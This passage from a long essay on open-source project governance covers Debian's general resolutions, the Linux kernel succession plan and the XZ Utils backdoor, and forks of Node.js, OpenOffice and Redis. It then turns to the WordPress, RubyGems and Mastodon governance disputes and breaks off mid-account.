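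Members preferred postponement to repeal by 257 to 122, and postponement also beat every other option on the ballot. It would have won under simple majority rule, so the three-to-one threshold did not impose the outcome. Any developer with five sponsors could also have proposed repeal again.

The objection is stronger for firmware. About 64 percent of those who took a side in 2006 supported a formal exception, but Debian did not write one into a foundation document until 2022. Ordinary resolutions may explain some of the delay, since they made an exception less urgent, but users whose hardware needed non-free firmware had good reason to think the rule too strict.

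The 2004 episode also showed that the contract can be too easy to change. The three-to-one rule counts only people who vote, and the quorum that year was 46 supporters in a project of 911 developers. A change that attracts little notice can therefore pass with few votes, and reversing it then takes a three-to-one majority. A higher quorum would help, but in a volunteer project with many inactive members it could also block changes that nearly everyone wants.

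### AI models and AI-written code

The same worry came up in 2025, when Mo Zhou proposed a resolution on AI models. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have declared that a model released under a free licence but without its training data or training program does not meet the Guidelines and cannot go into Debian's main collection. One reader of LWN's *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025) thought caution sensible but feared that anyone who later tried to relax the rule would face "an entrenched status quo". Zhou withdrew the proposal before a vote.

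In August 2026 the members voted on whether contributors may use large language models. One of the eight options would have added a ban to the Social Contract. It needed a three-to-one majority and got 144 votes for and 257 against, so it would have failed even under a simple majority. Another option would have banned AI-generated contributions without changing the contract. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that this option narrowly beat "None of the above", by 213 to 192, but lost to the winner by 251 to 139.

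The winning statement neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. It holds contributors responsible for what they submit and encourages them to disclose AI assistance without requiring it. By its own terms, it records the project's position at the time and can be changed without another general resolution, so members could easily revise it as the technology changed month by month.

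## Linux and XZ Utils: a succession plan and the lack of one

Debian and NixOS are both built on Linux, the kernel that Linus Torvalds started in 1991. A kernel is the core program of an operating system and divides the machine's memory and processors among other programs. Most Linux systems also include XZ Utils, a small set of file-compression tools that Lasse Collin maintained for years without pay. Neither Linux nor XZ Utils elects its leader. In January 2026, Linux adopted a written plan for replacing Torvalds in an emergency. Collin had no such plan when he began sharing control of XZ Utils in 2022 with someone who turned out to be an attacker.

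### Five weeks without Torvalds

More than 100 maintainers look after parts of the kernel in their own repositories. Torvalds normally decides which of their changes enter the main repository. Each new version starts with a merge window, a short period in which he accepts new features. LWN's *Leading items* counted 12,314 changes in the window that closed in December 2025. Developers then spend several weeks fixing bugs, with a new test version, called a release candidate, each week.

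On 16 September 2018, in *Linux 4.19-rc4 released, an apology, and a maintainership note*, Torvalds apologised for his unprofessional attacks on other developers and said he would take time off to get help with his behaviour. He asked Greg Kroah-Hartman, who already maintained the kernel's long-term versions, to finish the 4.19 release. Torvalds had also hoped to miss that year's Maintainers Summit, a meeting of leading kernel developers, but the others overruled him.

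Kroah-Hartman published the finished version on 22 October. In *Linux 4.19* (Greg KH, 2018), he handed the repository back to Torvalds and wished him "the joy of dealing with the merge window". He had taken over after the new features were in, so his job was mostly to accept fixes and judge when the version was ready. Everyone also knew that Torvalds had picked him and meant to return. The five weeks are therefore good evidence that someone else can run the main repository, but much weaker evidence that developers would accept another person's final say on a disputed feature.

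### From "no need for formality" to a plan

Seven years later Linux still had no written succession plan. Slashdot's *The Plan For Linux After Torvalds Has a Kernel of Truth* (2025) quotes Torvalds's view that there was "no need for formality", because a new leader would emerge naturally by earning the community's trust. The columnist Rupert Goodwins called this dangerous. He argued that a succession is an opportunity for people who dislike how things are, and that the kernel already had overstretched maintainers and companies pressing their own interests.

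Torvalds's contract with the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that pays him, ran out in the third quarter of 2025. He renewed it, and the renewal prompted the Foundation's advisers to discuss succession, he told ZDNet in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Kernel Community Drafts a Plan For Replacing Linus Torvalds*. Dan Williams, a kernel developer at Intel, then led a session on succession at the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo that December.

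LWN reports little disagreement among the developers. Several people could already commit changes to Torvalds's repository, so releases could continue without moving the project to another copy. The developers expected Torvalds to arrange his own replacement one day, but agreed they needed a process in case he couldn't. LWN's reporter told them that without one they would be playing "Calvinball", a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

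Williams wrote the Linux succession plan with Jonathan Corbet of LWN and posted it on 23 January 2026. Williams (2026) called it "a plan for a plan" in *Documentation*. Rudra, in *What Happens to Linux After Linus Torvalds?*, notes that it is the project's first formal succession process and that Torvalds signed the commit himself. It entered the kernel's documentation within a day. Three other developers had reviewed it beforehand, but the wider community had almost no time to comment. The advantage was that a leader with undisputed authority approved the procedure before anyone needed it. After van Rossum stepped down, Python's developers had to work out who could approve a constitution.

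### How the plan works

The procedure in the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity* is short:

1. It starts if the maintainers of the main repository become unwilling or unable to do the work, which includes arranging a handover.
2. Within 72 hours, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit opens a discussion with everyone invited to that summit. The backup is the chair of the Technical Advisory Board, a group that advises the Linux Foundation.
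3. The invitees and the board meet as soon as possible, online or in person, at a time that suits as many of them as possible. They may bring in other maintainers. If there has been no summit for 15 months, the board decides whom to invite.
4. The organiser chairs the meeting, which considers how to manage the main repository for the long-term health of the project and its community.
5. Within two weeks, a representative announces the next steps on a public mailing list.
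6. The Linux Foundation, guided by the board, does what is needed to carry them out.

The meeting would be fairly small. Linux Journal's *Linux Kernel 4.19 Released, Linus Torvalds Is Back* (2018) reported about 40 developers at that year's summit. The attendees could choose another single leader or give the job to a group, and they could take longer than two weeks to decide, since the announcement only has to cover the next steps.

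Rudra reports that many people expect Kroah-Hartman to succeed Torvalds, but the plan names nobody. An heir named in 2026 might retire or lose the community's confidence before the project needs one, whereas each summit produces a new list of invitees. According to LWN, Williams argued for relying on that list because both Torvalds and the community trust the people on it, and because together they know the whole project. *Succession Planning*, Third Bit's guide for project leaders, also argues against letting founders choose alone, because they are not objective about who should follow them and the project probably needs something different from what it needed when they started.

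The plan omits much that Python's constitution covers. It has no voting rule, so a divided meeting would have to invent one, and no limit on how many participants may work for one company. It assigns no one to declare that the repository's maintainers have become "unable" to do the work. Their inability would be obvious after a death but could be disputed during a long illness. The trigger refers to maintainers in the plural, so it is also unclear whether losing Torvalds would be enough if others with access kept publishing releases. The plan also provides no way to remove a leader who is willing and able to work but whom the developers no longer trust.

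The succession plan covers only the repository. Participants in the meeting have to consider the project's health, but the plan doesn't define what Linux is for or set rules that future leaders must keep. The licence is protected separately, because thousands of contributors hold the copyright in their own code and no new leader could relicense it alone.

A successor would also need to verify that incoming changes come from the maintainers who claim to have sent them. Maintainers sign their work with cryptographic keys to make this possible. At the Tokyo summit, Torvalds said that he had left home without some of those keys on his laptop, and that the missing ones were not in the kernel's shared store either. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who looks after the kernel's servers, was working on a more robust system, but LWN reports that it was not ready. Missing keys would be a bigger problem for someone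 taking over at three days' notice than they were for Torvalds on a trip.

Nobody has used the plan, so it is untested by the standard applied to the other cases. Torvalds was still publishing release candidates in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*.

Smaller handovers better show how kernel developers choose successors in practice. Stephen Rothwell had long run linux-next, where developers combine and test pending changes before a merge window. In *linux-next*, Rothwell (2025) announced that he would leave in January 2026 and that Mark Brown, who had filled in for him before, would take over. In April 2026, Andrew Morton said that he intended to begin stepping away from the kernel's memory-management code, which he had maintained since before it became a separate part of the project. LWN's *Leading items* from May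 2026 reports that David Hildenbrand would manage the tree that brings that code together. How to divide the rest of Morton's work was still undecided, but his colleagues could discuss it in person with both men.

### How XZ Utils changed hands

Collin and a few helpers designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and it became widely used, including for distributing the Linux kernel. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the project's later history in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

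In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. More followed, and even in retrospect they seem harmless too. In April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that one of Jia Tan's patches had still not been accepted, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might take a bigger role, since his own resources were clearly too limited.

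The messages then got harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote in June. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

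The journalist Brian Krebs observed that the email addresses behind these complaints appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks someone probably invented the complainers to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, and he believes it worked. It is less clear that the pressure worked, because Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the worst of the emails arrived. The pressure was hard to resist partly because the project was short of people, as the complaints said, and someone capable was offering to help.

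Jia Tan's access then grew in steps:

| Date | New access |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Membership of the project's group on GitHub, with no special powers |
| November 2022 | Bug reports, which now went to Collin and Jia Tan together |
| By the end of December 2022 | Direct changes to the repository |
| March 2023 | Publishing releases, and reports from Google's automated bug-finding service |
| January 2024 | The project's web page |

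Jia Tan published a release less than 17 months after sending the first patch, then waited another 11 months before publishing one with a backdoor. That release, dated 24 February 2024, contained a hidden way into some of the computers that installed it.

Collin had more or less done what Third Bit advises leaders to do: hand over gradually, share tasks with a successor first, and make sure that at least two people hold each critical credential. But either he or his successor could publish a release without the other. Giving a second person that power protects a project against losing the first, but it also gives an attacker another person to impersonate or bribe, or another position to take.

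Requiring both maintainers to approve every release would have been safer if each had checked the other's work, but that was a lot to expect from one exhausted founder and one trusted helper. The repository lists Collin as the committer of a late February 2024 change by Jia Tan, which contained an error that quietly disabled a security feature. Cox thinks Collin probably just missed it.

### A chance discovery

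Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was investigating why remote logins on a test machine had become slow when he traced the problem to XZ Utils. On 28 March 2024 he privately warned Debian and other distributors about the backdoor. Debian went back to an older version the same day, and Freund published his findings the next day. By then the backdoored releases had reached Debian's testing version and a beta of Fedora, another Linux system. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent and credits Freund with averting a large-scale security catastrophe.

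Testers at Red Hat, the company behind Fedora, had already seen errors in early March, and Jia Tan answered with a fix that concealed the cause. An engineer outside the project could trace the problem because anyone could examine the software, which counts in favour of open source. The project's own arrangements did not contribute to the discovery, since the attacker was responsible for releases.

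The signatures on the releases did not help either. *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), a statement that Collin published under his user name, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the two bad releases. A signature shows who made a release, and by then people had reason to accept Jia Tan's releases, so Jia Tan did not need to steal anything, unlike the thief in the example of Ruth's library.

Collin had kept sole control of the project's original website and code server, which helped him recover. Jia Tan had access only to what was on GitHub. Collin cut off the web address and mail forwarding he had shared, and moved the projects back to where they had been hosted before. GitHub had suspended both men's accounts and did not restore Collin's until 2 April. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after the discovery.

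### Who vouches for a successor

In an earlier case, from 2018, a stranger gained control of the JavaScript package event-stream by emailing its author, Dominic Tarr, and offering to maintain it. Tarr no longer used the package and gave the stranger the right to publish it. Other programs still depended on it, and the new maintainer soon added code meant to steal from users of a bitcoin wallet. A longer trial period was the natural recommendation after event-stream, but it did not expose Jia Tan, who did good work throughout a trial of more than a year.

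Good patches show that a contributor is competent and patient, but a well-funded attacker can be both. The people who would meet under the Linux plan have usually worked together for many years, argued in person, and built reputations they would lose by cheating. When Rothwell handed linux-next to Brown, other developers could judge Brown from their own dealings with him. Nobody around XZ could judge Jia Tan that way, and the only accounts urging a change of maintainer probably belonged to the attacker.

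A known circle can overlook good people outside it, and its members can all be wrong about a friend. Someone who has attended summits for ten years might still take a bribe or give in to a threat. Most small projects also have no circle to choose from, and Collin had no group of trusted colleagues available when he accepted help from a newcomer. OpenSSF's silver badge requires a project to be able to survive the loss of any one person, which gives maintainers in his position another reason to find a second person, and perhaps to take the first who offers.

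### After the backdoor

Less than three weeks after Freund's discovery, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, published an alert about a "Failed Credible Takeover Attempt" (relayed by Openwall, 2024). People with little previous involvement in a project had asked to become its maintainers, supposedly to fix urgent flaws. The OpenJS Foundation gave them no access. Its advantage was that several people saw the messages, so no single tired maintainer had to decide how to answer.

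The most demanding level of OpenSSF's current security baseline requires projects to have a policy of reviewing contributors before giving them access to sensitive resources. It recommends that the review establish who the person is, for example by confirming a link to a known organisation. Such a check might have stopped Jia Tan, or at least forced the attacker to build a much more elaborate false identity. It would also count against honest volunteers who work alone or prefer not to use their real names, and open source has always depended on some of them. Fear of another XZ can also be used to justify less careful decisions, as when the organisation behind Ruby's package index cited security in 2025 as it removed long-standing maintainers.

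The bad XZ releases contained material that was missing from the public repository, where other developers would normally look. Two operating systems, Arch Linux and Haiku, switched within days to building XZ from the repository itself, as Cox's timeline records. This reduces what anyone with release rights can do unseen, without requiring a judgement of that person's character.

Collin's funding changed only modestly. In January 2025 he opened an account for donations, but he refused any from people in Finland because of Finnish law on collecting money. In his statement he also promised an article on what others can learn from the attack, though it was taking much longer than he had expected. Anthropic is giving $1.5 million to the Python Software Foundation, which has a board and a budget. It is harder to fund a person maintaining a small library in the evenings on that scale. Money would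 have given Collin more time, and perhaps made the complaints easier to ignore, but he still would not have known who Jia Tan was.

Linux is better funded than XZ Utils but still has too few people to review code. LWN reports that a small number of developers do most of the reviewing in memory management. AI tools now find many bugs before a human looks, and Hildenbrand wants to keep the tools' reviews off the public mailing lists because he worries that beginners will be discouraged if a machine has already found most of the problems. Matthew Wilcox, another kernel developer, tells newcomers to start by reviewing other people's patches, which is also how their colleagues get to know them.

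## Node.js, OpenOffice and Redis: contributors leave and copy the project

If Linux developers stopped trusting their leader, they could copy the kernel and continue elsewhere. Contributors to three other projects did this when they objected to the company in charge. They left OpenOffice, an office suite, in 2010; Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, in 2014; and Redis, a database that websites use to fetch data quickly, in 2024.

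### Node.js: the fork rejoins the original

Ryan Dahl released Node.js in 2009 and soon joined Joyent, a cloud-computing company that came to own the project's trademark. He stepped back from leading the project in January 2012. The next two leaders were also Joyent employees, so the company kept control.

Some contributors disliked this. According to InfoQ (2015), they did not want any single company to hold the project, and they did not want to have to persuade its leader to accept every improvement. The number of changes going into Node.js fell throughout 2014. In October, Joyent (2014) proposed an advisory board that would include core contributors and representatives of IBM, Netflix, PayPal and other companies. The board would give "input and guidance", so the project's leaders would still make the decisions.

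In December Fedor Indutny, a long-standing core developer, started a fork called io.js. Isaac Schlueter, who had led Node.js after Dahl, wrote in *Io.js* (2014) that the group hoped to merge with the original project one day. A technical committee ran the fork. The project's *WORKING GROUPS* let the committee approve groups to take responsibility for particular jobs, such as the website. Mikeal Rogers, one of the organisers, told InfoQ (2014) that merging would be fairly simple. Joyent had dropped its legal agreement for contributors, so each project could freely take the other's changes.

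Version 1.0 of io.js came out in January 2015 and version 2.0 by May. InfoQ noted that version numbers mean little, but several leading contributors had also begun sending their work to io.js.

In February, Joyent announced that it would move Node.js to a foundation with a technical committee of core developers. Its chief executive, Scott Hammond, said in ADTmag's *Open Source Node.js To Get its Own Foundation* (2015) that the fork had little to do with the decision, because he had been considering a foundation since joining the company about six months earlier. The October proposal partly supports his account, but it offered contributors only an advisory role. Joyent offered them the committee in February, a month after the first io.js release, so the fork probably improved the terms even if Hammond already wanted a foundation.

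Developers from the two technical committees met for six months, according to the Linux Foundation, which hosted the new Node.js Foundation. Wolfgang (2015) reported in *io.js voted to join the Node.js Foundation* that the io.js committee voted in May to join. The Linux Foundation announced the merger on 16 June. The first joint release, in September, combined the two code bases under the Node.js name.

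Rod Vagg, from io.js, chaired the technical steering committee. Most of the other directors listed by Node.js came from companies such as IBM, Intel and Microsoft, so sponsors had a large say over the foundation's money, while developers still made the technical decisions. The foundation later merged with another to form the OpenJS Foundation, which turned away the suspicious people who asked to become maintainers in 2024. The open governance that io.js had promised survived under the Node.js name, and users had to choose between two versions for less than a year.

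### OpenOffice: the name goes elsewhere

Sun Microsystems bought a commercial office suite and published its code as OpenOffice in 2000. Oracle acquired the project when it bought Sun in January 2010. Contributors doubted that Oracle would look after it, and on 28 September they announced a fork, LibreOffice, and a body to run it, The Document Foundation (TDF). In *Let's put an end to the speculation*, TDF later credited its founders with a noble goal and "a bit of healthy recklessness".

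The founders invited Oracle to join them and donate the OpenOffice name. Oracle kept the name and asked TDF's supporters to leave OpenOffice's community council because of a conflict of interest. The first stable version of LibreOffice came out in January 2011, and the main Linux distributors soon switched to it. Oracle stopped selling OpenOffice that April. In June it gave the code and the name to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many projects.

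Joyent had put the Node.js name into a foundation that the departed developers could join on good terms. Oracle gave the OpenOffice name to a group other than the developers who had left, and the two projects never merged. Apache OpenOffice released version 4.1 in 2014 and then little except maintenance updates for years. By 2016 its volunteers were openly discussing whether to close the project, because they had too few developers to fix security flaws promptly. Both suites stayed under free licences, but many people kept downloading OpenOffice because they knew the name, and so got the suite with fewer people to fix it.

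LibreOffice's founders also wanted a project that no company could control. Donors gave The Document Foundation its starting capital in eight days, according to the foundation's *The foundation behind LibreOffice* (2026). The foundation now holds the trademarks, web domains and donations. Contributors can apply for membership after more than three months of work. Members elect the board and the committee that decides on membership.

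### LibreOffice and its largest contributor

Collabora, a company that sells office software based on LibreOffice, became the project's largest corporate contributor. In October 2020, it moved its work on the online version out of TDF, as announced in *an Online move* (Meeks, 2020). A worse dispute followed over decisions TDF's board had made while its members included people from Collabora and another company, CIB.

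*Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* (Brockmeier, 2026) presents both sides of the dispute. TDF had awarded development contracts to companies with representatives on its board, and had let companies use the LibreOffice trademark for free to sell the suite in app stores. TDF says its lawyers found these decisions incompatible with German non-profit law, and that audits in 2023 and 2024 confirmed a risk to its non-profit status. Thorsten Behrens, who sat on the board while running one of the companies, replied that everyone had been trying to help TDF and that the board ended the trademark arrangement in 2022 once it learned of the problem.

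In January 2026 the board adopted new bylaws by five votes to one. Members must now resign if their employer is involved in a legal claim of this kind, and the membership committee can expel those who refuse and bar them for at least three years. By early April the committee had removed about 30 people with ties to Collabora. Collabora's *TDF ejects its core developers* counts among them seven of the ten most prolific core developers in the project's history, excluding release engineers. The board's term had run out in February, and the committee had not started the election due the previous October.

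TDF's spokesman, Italo Vignoli, argued that a foundation "even partially governed" by people from its largest commercial contributor is really a subsidiary. The conflict of interest deserved a remedy, since a company should not help decide on its own contracts. But Python handles the same danger by limiting each employer to two council seats, while still letting employees vote. TDF took votes away from people who had never sat on its board, shortly before an overdue election, and declined to publish the audits it relied on. LibreOffice still has its free licence, but its promise of government by contributors is considerably weaker.

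Collabora moved its copy of the code to its own server and announced a smaller, separate office suite, though it would still contribute to LibreOffice where that made sense. "We seem to be back where we were fifteen years ago," the company wrote. In 2010 Oracle had the OpenOffice name and the departing contributors had much of the expertise. Heather Meeker's *The Schisms of Open/Libre/Only Office* finds a similar division in 2026, with the trademark at TDF and the engineering talent at Collabora.

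TDF had prepared by hiring developers. Brockmeier reports that in the year before the removals, Collabora's staff wrote 43 percent of LibreOffice's patches and TDF's staff wrote 37 percent. In the year to September 2026, according to *State of the Project* (Vignoli, 2026), TDF's staff wrote 41 percent, volunteers 22 percent and all seven contributing companies together 37 percent. The two periods overlap by about six months, so the companies' share has probably fallen further since April than these figures show.

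Users have seen little disruption. *LibreOffice project and community recap* (Saunders, 2026) reports that the version released in August 2026 passed 9.4 million downloads in eight weeks. Much of the work in that version predates the split, though, and a shortage of experienced developers would take longer to show.

### Redis: a fork within days

Salvatore Sanfilippo released Redis in 2009 and stopped maintaining it in June 2020, saying he preferred writing new code to looking after a large project. He left it to his employer, Redis Labs, which already owned the trademark and later renamed itself Redis. Two of its employees took over and formed a small core team that included developers from Amazon and Alibaba. The team made technical decisions together, but the company could still choose the licence for future versions.

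Redis had always used the BSD licence, which lets people reuse code for nearly any purpose, including in products with restrictive terms. Amazon and other cloud companies sold Redis as a hosted service without having to pay the company that developed it. On 20 March 2024 that company announced that new versions would come under a choice of two restrictive licences, which ITPro's *Linux Foundation unveils Redis alternative, 'Valkey'* names as RSALv2 and SSPLv1. The first bars selling the software as a competing hosted service. The second requires anyone who sells such a service to publish all the code that runs it. The company did not need permission from outside contributors, because the BSD licence, unlike Linux's, already let it reuse their code under restrictive terms.

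The same licence let contributors copy the last free version. The Stack explained that businesses that had built Redis into their products could stay on an old version, probably accept the new terms for their own software, or switch to something else. Madelyn Olson, a Redis maintainer at Amazon, and a colleague at Alibaba Cloud immediately led a fork under the temporary name "placeholderkv". The Linux Foundation (2024) announced it as Valkey on 28 March, eight days after the licence change, and a test release followed on 16 April. *Forking Ahead* (Lorusso, 2025) lists Amazon, Ericsson, Oracle and Google as the employers of the founding contributors. Amazon and Google were soon selling hosted versions, so their customers could move to Valkey without running it themselves.

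Sanfilippo returned to the company in late 2024 and argued for an open-source licence. In May 2025, Redis 8 added the AGPL as a third licence option. This open-source licence requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the changes. The company's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, wrote that the 2024 licence change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had hurt relations with the community.

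Redis and Valkey are therefore both open source now, but only Valkey has kept the original commitment to the BSD licence, which is much looser than the AGPL. The founder's return and the loss of contributors both pushed the company towards the AGPL, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. The two interact, because managers listen more carefully to complaints from people who could leave.

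Leaving usually means giving something up, which weakens the threat to leave. A customer who leaves a shop loses its goods, and an employee who resigns leaves the product behind, though a mass resignation can still be powerful, as OpenAI's staff showed when they threatened one in 2023. Developers who fork an open-source project keep the code, so their threat to leave is more believable, and the people in charge would face a new competitor as well as the loss of contributors.

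The threat of a fork can restrain a company, much as it restrains a founder-leader, even when nobody forks. Suppose a company controls a free database and could earn an extra $10 million a year by restricting the licence if everyone stayed. But it expects that its best outside developers would start a fork and draw away customers worth $15 million a year, so it leaves the licence alone.

Now suppose the company employs everyone who understands the code. Outsiders still have the legal right to copy it, but they could not maintain the copy, so the company expects to lose little and restricts the licence. Whether the threat of a copy restrains a company depends on what the people in control believe would happen, and they can misjudge it or decide to accept the loss. Trollope's account suggests that Redis was willing to lose the cloud companies.

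Hirschman also warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, though they would have been the most effective critics had they stayed. OpenOffice lost many such people in 2010 and never got them back. In 2026, TDF instead took away its critics' votes first, which gave Collabora's developers few options except to leave.

### What a fork needs

The three cases suggest five conditions for a successful fork:

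1. The developers can copy everything needed to build and test the software. Most open-source projects publish this, unlike AI labs that keep their model weights secret.
2. The licence lets them change and distribute the copy. Valkey's developers had to start from the last BSD version, because the new terms would have prevented cloud companies from selling later ones on the same basis.
3. Enough of the people who understand the code come along. Indutny and Olson were already core developers of the projects they copied.
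4. Somebody pays for the servers and the work. Donors did this for LibreOffice, and large companies did it for Valkey.
5. Users learn the new name and trust it. The Linux distributors helped LibreOffice by installing it by default, and the cloud companies helped Valkey by selling it.

Nearly every open-source project meets the first two conditions, so people usually have the right to fork it, but they are much less often able to do it well. Collin's users could have copied XZ Utils at any time, but a fork would have needed the same scarce labour as the original.

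### The cost of splitting

A fork can also replace one adequate project with two weak ones. Developers fix the same flaw twice, or fix it in one version and leave it in the other. Users have to work out which version will last. Producing OSS says that most forks fail, which makes the threat of forking look even weaker.

For *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (2012), the software researchers Gregorio Robles and Jesús González-Barahona collected 220 notable forks, relying heavily on Wikipedia, and recorded when and why each began and what became of it. Forks occurred in every kind of software and had become more frequent. Very few merged with the original project, as the Node.js fork later did, so a group that forks should expect the division to last.

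The survey gives less support to the claim that forks usually fail, since in many cases both versions were still active. But a fork abandoned after a month would rarely have had a Wikipedia entry, so the sample leaves out many failures, and the handbook could still be right about attempted forks in general. Some forks in the survey began after the original developers had stopped, so they rescued work that would otherwise have been lost rather than dividing a working team.

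Large companies can pay for two versions of Redis, whereas a small project might lose its only two maintainers to a quarrel. A split can also become harder to reverse when the two versions have different licences. Node.js and io.js could exchange code freely, which made their merger easier. Redis can still copy improvements from Valkey under the BSD licence, but Valkey cannot take code from Redis 8 without accepting the AGPL's conditions, and its developers and their employers have so far had little reason to accept them.

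## WordPress, RubyGems and Mastodon: what a foundation owns

Many projects rely on a foundation to hold the name, accounts and servers that a fork leaves behind, but foundations differ in what they own. A non-profit might own little more than a trademark, or pay for servers without controlling who can log in to them.

WordPress, the software behind more than 40 percent of websites, has a foundation that owns its name. RubyGems and Bundler, two tools that install packages for the programming language Ruby, relied on a non-profit called Ruby Central for money. Mastodon, software for running a social network across many independent servers, passed from its founder to a non-profit in November 2025. Different people held the parts of each project:

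| | WordPress | RubyGems and Bundler, before September 2025 | Mastodon, after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Free licence; the founder leads the maintainers | Free licence; volunteers and part-time contractors maintain it | Free licence; the non-profit's staff and volunteers maintain it |
| Name | The foundation, with exclusive commercial rights licensed to the founder's company | Disputed: a maintainer claims the Bundler name | The non-profit |
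| Servers and accounts | The founder owns the main website | Ruby Central paid for the servers; five developers administered the code account | The organisation runs two large servers; other people run thousands |
| Money | Mostly companies that pay developers directly | Ruby Central, from grants and sponsors | The non-profit, largely from donations |
| Appointments | A small board that includes the founder | Ruby Central's board chose new directors; maintainers chose new maintainers | The non-profit's board |

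### WordPress: a foundation without the website

Matt Mullenweg started WordPress with Mike Little in 2003 and still leads the project. He is also a director of the WordPress Foundation and chief executive of Automattic, which sells WordPress hosting. He has said he personally owns WordPress.org, the site that distributes the software, its updates and its plugins (add-ons, mostly by other developers).

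Automattic gave the WordPress trademark to the Foundation in 2010, and the Foundation licensed it straight back to Automattic for commercial use, exclusively and permanently. The founder therefore gave up less control than the transfer suggested. A hosting company that wanted a licence to trade under the WordPress name would have to ask Automattic, its competitor.

WP Engine is one of the largest of those competitors. In September 2024 Mullenweg called it a "cancer to WordPress". *Automattic vs. WP Engine* (Tsai, 2024) collects the opening exchanges. Mullenweg complained that the company profited from WordPress, gave little back and switched off important features. WP Engine's lawyers replied that an Automattic executive had threatened to "go to war" unless WP Engine handed over a share of its revenue worth tens of millions of dollars. Automattic had invested in WP Engine in 2011, and Mullenweg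 had spoken at its conference a year before the dispute.

On 25 September Mullenweg blocked WP Engine's servers from WordPress.org. WordPress gets updates from that site by default, so WP Engine's customers could no longer install or update plugins in the usual way, even to fix security flaws. WP Engine sued on 2 October.

Ten days later, according to *WP Engine and Automattic Trade Accusations*, Mullenweg took over the WordPress.org page for Advanced Custom Fields, a popular plugin that WP Engine owned. He replaced the plugin with a copy called Secure Custom Fields, citing security and a site rule that allows changes to a plugin without its developer's consent. Sites that updated automatically from WordPress.org received the copy. People who fork a program usually have to persuade its users to switch, but Mullenweg could switch these sites himself because he controlled the plugin directory.

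Mullenweg told the court that he had "no obligation to provide" WP Engine with WordPress.org's resources (Roth, 2024, *WordPress cofounder asks court to dismiss WP Engine's lawsuit*). This is a reasonable reading of the software licence, which covers the code and gives nobody a right to use another person's servers. WP Engine argued that it had built its business on public promises of open access. It also accused Automattic of publicising its gift of the trademark to the foundation without disclosing that the foundation had licensed it back. Because the software connects every site to WordPress.org by default, few users had reason to think WordPress.org belonged to one man.

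In December 2024 a federal judge in California ordered Automattic to stop blocking WP Engine and interfering with its plugins, according to *WordPress parent company must stop blocking WP Engine, judge rules*. The order was a preliminary injunction, which preserves the earlier situation until a trial. Automattic objected that the judge had ruled before the two sides exchanged evidence.

In September 2025 the judge dismissed WP Engine's claim of attempted extortion for good, Courthouse News reported, and kept only parts of its claim that it had relied on Automattic's promises. WP Engine's defamation and fraud claims went ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *WordPress Must Face Defamation, Fraud Claims in Trademark Suit* (2025). Automattic then countersued over WP Engine's use of the WordPress name. PPC Land's *Automattic files counterclaims in WP Engine trademark dispute* quotes WP Engine's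 reply that this use follows long industry practice and is fair use.

WP Engine's antitrust claims survived in September 2026, though Automattic won on seven other points (Montti, *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims*, 2026). The parties have also fought over deleted messages. In April a magistrate judge found it plausible that Mullenweg had deleted relevant documents or let others delete them (Law360, *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al*). By October a judge was leaning against penalties because he did not see enough to find that anyone had destroyed evidence (*Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic*, 2026).

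The Foundation has joined the case on Automattic's side and filed its own counterclaims. webhosting.today's *WP Engine counsel seeks WordPress Foundation dissolution as WordCamp Europe opens* (2026) reports that WP Engine's lawyers now want the Foundation dissolved. Dissolution would not in itself change who controls WordPress.org, which the Foundation doesn't own.

Automattic's board tried to restrain Mullenweg in September 2026 by putting him on leave on a Wednesday. He told staff that directors had "conspired" behind his back (Cole, 2026, *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'*). By Saturday he was chairman and chief executive again. The company explained neither decision (Dina, 2026, *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days*), so it is unclear whether the directors changed their minds or lacked the power to keep him on leave. Even if he had lost the job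 permanently, he would still have owned WordPress.org.

### RubyGems: who held the permissions

Ruby Central began in 2001 as a conference organiser. It also helped pay for RubyGems.org, the public index from which programmers fetch Ruby packages, while volunteers did most of the work of running it. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, a non-profit that the developer André Arko had founded to pay people to work on Bundler and RubyGems. Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, found nothing in the merger agreement that gave Ruby Central control of the two tools.

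The most detailed record of the permissions is *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026), which Richard Schneeman wrote for Ruby Central after joining its open-source committee in October 2025. He used access logs, internal messages and more than 20 hours of interviews and follow-up. In August 2025 five developers had administrator permissions on GitHub, the service that hosted the code: Arko, Samuel Giddins, Martin Emde, Hiroshi Shibata and Colby Swandale. Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, did not. Ruby Central had lost its last administrator access in February, when Arko removed the administrator who held it on the organisation's behalf.

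The same GitHub account contained private files for running RubyGems.org and determined who could install new versions of the site. Ruby Central was responsible for a service that held users' personal data, but Haught had to ask one of a departing worker's colleagues to end that worker's access.

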